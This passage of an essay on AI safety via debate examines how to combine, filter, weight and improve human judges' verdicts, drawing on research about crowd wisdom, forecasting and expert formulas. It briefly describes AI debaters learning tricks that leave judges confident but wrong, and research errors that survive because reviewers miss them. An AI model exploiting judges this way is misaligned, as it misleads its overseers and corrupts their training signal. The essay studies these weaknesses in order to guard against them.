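Discussion had looked much more promising in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017). The researchers asked an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires for numerical estimates, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then had one minute to agree on an answer in groups of five. The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual answers.

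But one group's answer was no better than the average of five separate people's, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. The large benefit appeared only when the researchers combined groups that had not spoken to each other. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, and it slightly reduced their overall bias. Averaging across groups then removed much of the remaining error. Carro and colleagues measured people's accuracy after a single discussion, and Navajas and colleagues' results don't suggest that one discussion alone should help much.

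The type of question also matters. Suppose a tower is 330 metres tall and four groups estimate 250, 290, 360 and 420 metres. Their average is exactly right. If they were asked instead whether the tower is taller than 300 metres, two groups would say yes and two no, so the vote would be tied. Debate judges choose between two answers, so one judge's overestimate can't cancel another's underestimate in this way.

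People estimating the height of a tower may also remember different useful facts, while debate judges who know nothing about a subject mostly have the same transcript to discuss. I expect discussion would help more if each judge had read a different debate on the question. Researchers could then combine one verdict from each of several groups. When Navajas and colleagues averaged revised answers from people in different groups, five people were enough to beat the average of everyone's first answers.

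### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Judges' confidence is some guide to whether they are right. In a pool of human verdicts that Carro and colleagues analysed, 61.3% were correct overall, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% of those given with at least 85. Only 27.6% of the verdicts, apparently about 60, had a confidence of at least 85, so the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from roughly 64% to 86%.

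The verdicts below that threshold must have been right about 56% of the time. A developer training an AI on 1,000 debates can discard them and keep the 276 most confident verdicts, although the AI may then learn little about how to behave on difficult questions. But someone who needs to know whether a particular reactor design is safe can't switch to an easier question, so low confidence is a reason to delay the decision or find better evidence.

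Confidence can also determine how much each vote counts, as in Carro and colleagues' weighted vote. If judges err independently and we know that a judge is right with probability *p*, the best weight for that judge's vote is

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)),

as Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so the first can outvote five of the second. This works well if the numbers come from a track record. If they come from the judges' own confidence, an overconfident judge who claims 90% and deserves 60% can outvote five equally good colleagues.

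UK AISI's research agenda suggests testing two ways to use raters' confidence: giving less weight to a person's less confident choices, and giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. It also suggests testing whether raters should have more time to reflect. More time might improve each verdict, but developers would have fewer verdicts to train on.

Training debaters to win could make judges' confidence a worse guide to whether they are right. In Bowman's version of debate, a debater gets a higher reward when the judge is more confident in its answer, so training favours anything that makes judges feel sure. The opponent has an equal incentive to make them doubt, which gives some protection. Consultants argue without an opponent, and in Carro and colleagues' study they raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly.

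A few successful tricks could spoil the filter. Suppose 1,000 debates produce 276 confident verdicts, of which 207 are right. If liars then learn a trick that wins 50 of the other debates and leaves the judge very confident each time, there will be 326 confident verdicts with still only 207 right, and their accuracy will fall from 75% to 63%. Overall accuracy will fall by less than three points, because the judges would have got many of those 50 debates wrong anyway. A developer who monitored only overall accuracy might barely notice.

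In a related argument, Bowkis and colleagues say that if AI systems are trained to do research that people approve of, the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers who filter debates by confidence could watch for such mistakes by regularly including questions with known answers and checking the accuracy of confident verdicts separately.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

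Psychologists have compared overall impressions with scoring rules since the 1950s. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend, with those of a simple formula. The formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, though experts did roughly as well in many of the studies.

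Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) compared expert judgment with formulas in hiring and university admissions, where both can use the same information. When experts combined test scores, interview ratings and other evidence in their heads, their predictions correlated at 0.28 with later job performance, compared with 0.44 when a formula combined the evidence. People still supply many of the ratings when a formula is used, but they don't decide how to combine them.

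Consistency probably explains part of the formulas' advantage. An expert may give an interview a lot of weight one day and very little the next, while a formula gives identical candidates the same score. The weights don't have to be perfect, since Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that weighting every relevant factor equally often works surprisingly well. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg found that formulas fitted to clinicians' own diagnoses tended to be slightly more accurate than the clinicians. A model trained to predict debate verdicts might similarly average out judges' random inconsistencies, but it would also copy any bias they share.

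Judges could score a debate by checking whether each quotation supports its claim, whether each debater answered the main objection, and whether the conclusion follows. But adding up the scores could favor the wrong debater. Suppose Alice's five steps score 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1 out of 10, and Bob's all score 6. Alice has the higher average, but if her conclusion depends on every step, the step that scored 1 leaves it unsupported.

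Meehl described a similar problem, in which a formula might correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every week, until someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Experts are usually too ready to find such exceptions, which is one reason formulas beat them. But a good rebuttal in a debate is often this kind of fact, so a rule for debates would have to let one fatal objection decide the result. Someone would then have to judge whether the objection is fatal.

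A compromise is to keep the overall judgement but delay it. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a way to do this for major business decisions in 2019, called the mediating assessments protocol. Before looking at the evidence, the decision-makers list the questions that matter. They then assess each one independently of the others, relying on facts as far as possible. They discuss the overall decision only when all the assessments are complete, and may then use their intuition.

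The idea comes partly from interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one at a time, then closed their eyes and rated how good a soldier each would be. According to Kahneman's later account, the six scores together predicted performance much better than the old interviews had. He also reported that the intuitive rating, which interviewers gave only after collecting the evidence in an orderly way, did just as well.

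Delaying the verdict may not be enough in a debate. In the Quest lawsuit experiments, people's ratings of separate arguments drifted towards one side before they knew they would have to decide. Giving each point to a different person would be safer. One could check a quotation without knowing which debater used it, and another could assess a statistical claim without seeing the rest of the transcript. Even then, if the list of points is fixed, debaters might learn to score well on it while misleading the judge about something that isn't on it.

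### Reliable rankings can still be wrong

Research on marking essays seems to favour the opposite approach. In comparative judgement, which builds on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s, teachers see two essays and quickly choose the better one, without scoring spelling, structure and argument separately. A statistical model much like the Elo system then turns many such choices into a ranking.

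San Verhavert and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 assessments of this kind and found that 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work produced a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 produced 0.90. A reliability of 1 would mean that a new set of comparisons would give the same ranking. So holistic judgements can be reliable if there are enough of them. Comparing two things is also often easier than giving either a score.

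Reliability shows only that judges would reach the same result again. Suppose each debate judge has a 70% chance of choosing whichever side wrote more, regardless of who is right. A majority of a 25-judge jury would then pick that side about 98% of the time, and two such juries would agree in 97% of debates. If the side that wrote more is right half the time, each jury would also be right about half the time.

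This matters less for essays, because the considered opinion of experienced teachers is close to what people mean by a good essay, but a claim about supersonic aircraft is true or false whatever the judges think. Comparative judgement might still help measure confidence. Two equally confident judges may report 80 and 60, but researchers could show people two finished debates and ask which winner made the more convincing case. The resulting ranking would identify the weakest verdicts without depending on how each judge uses the scale.

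Researchers have so far applied voting, confidence weighting, confidence filtering and discussion to human verdicts in AI debates. No published experiment seems to have tested combining judges' scores by a formula, the mediating assessments protocol, or comparative judgement of whole transcripts. A first test could use existing debates with known answers and randomly assign judges to give their verdict either immediately or after giving separate scores.

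### Finding and training better judges

Developers could also try to improve the individual judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges" for debate. Their inspiration is the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. The best of them, called superforecasters, were more accurate than many professionals and stayed accurate for years.

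The lasting success of superforecasters matters because picking the top scorers on a test can easily reward luck. If 100 equally good judges are each right 70% of the time, three or four of them will score at least 18 out of 20 on a practice test by chance, then fall back to about 70% on the next test. Superforecasters mostly didn't fall back, so the tournaments had found real skill. A second test on new questions would provide the same check on debate judges before anybody relied on them.

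Training also helped forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, where less than an hour of instruction in probability and common biases reduced forecasting errors by about 6% to 11% compared with an untrained group. Working in teams helped as well. But forecasters usually learn the outcome within months and receive a score, while debate judges can get such feedback only in practice debates. Irving and Askell list as an open question whether judging skill carries over to other subjects.

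They would ideally like to identify good judges without needing the right answers. One of their suggestions is to compare each person's verdicts with those of other judges, which is partly how Khan and colleagues chose the people who reached 88% accuracy. If the candidate is right with probability *q*, the other judge with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

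*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

Choosing the candidate judge who agrees more often with other judges works when those judges are right 70% of the time. A candidate who is right 80% of the time then agrees with them in 62% of debates, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees in 54%. On misleading questions where the other judges are right only 30% of the time, the method picks the worse candidate, who agrees with them in 46% of debates, compared with 38% for the better one.

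Irving and Askell also suggest comparing judges with known experts or with people who have had more time. A judge who resists a popular mistake could score well on those comparisons, provided that time or expertise corrects the mistake.

Selecting and training judges may also make them more alike. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right in 78% of debates. If training raises each judge to 75% but leads all three to make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is right in only 75%. Developers choosing a panel therefore need to measure how often its members are wrong about the same debates, as well as how often each is right.
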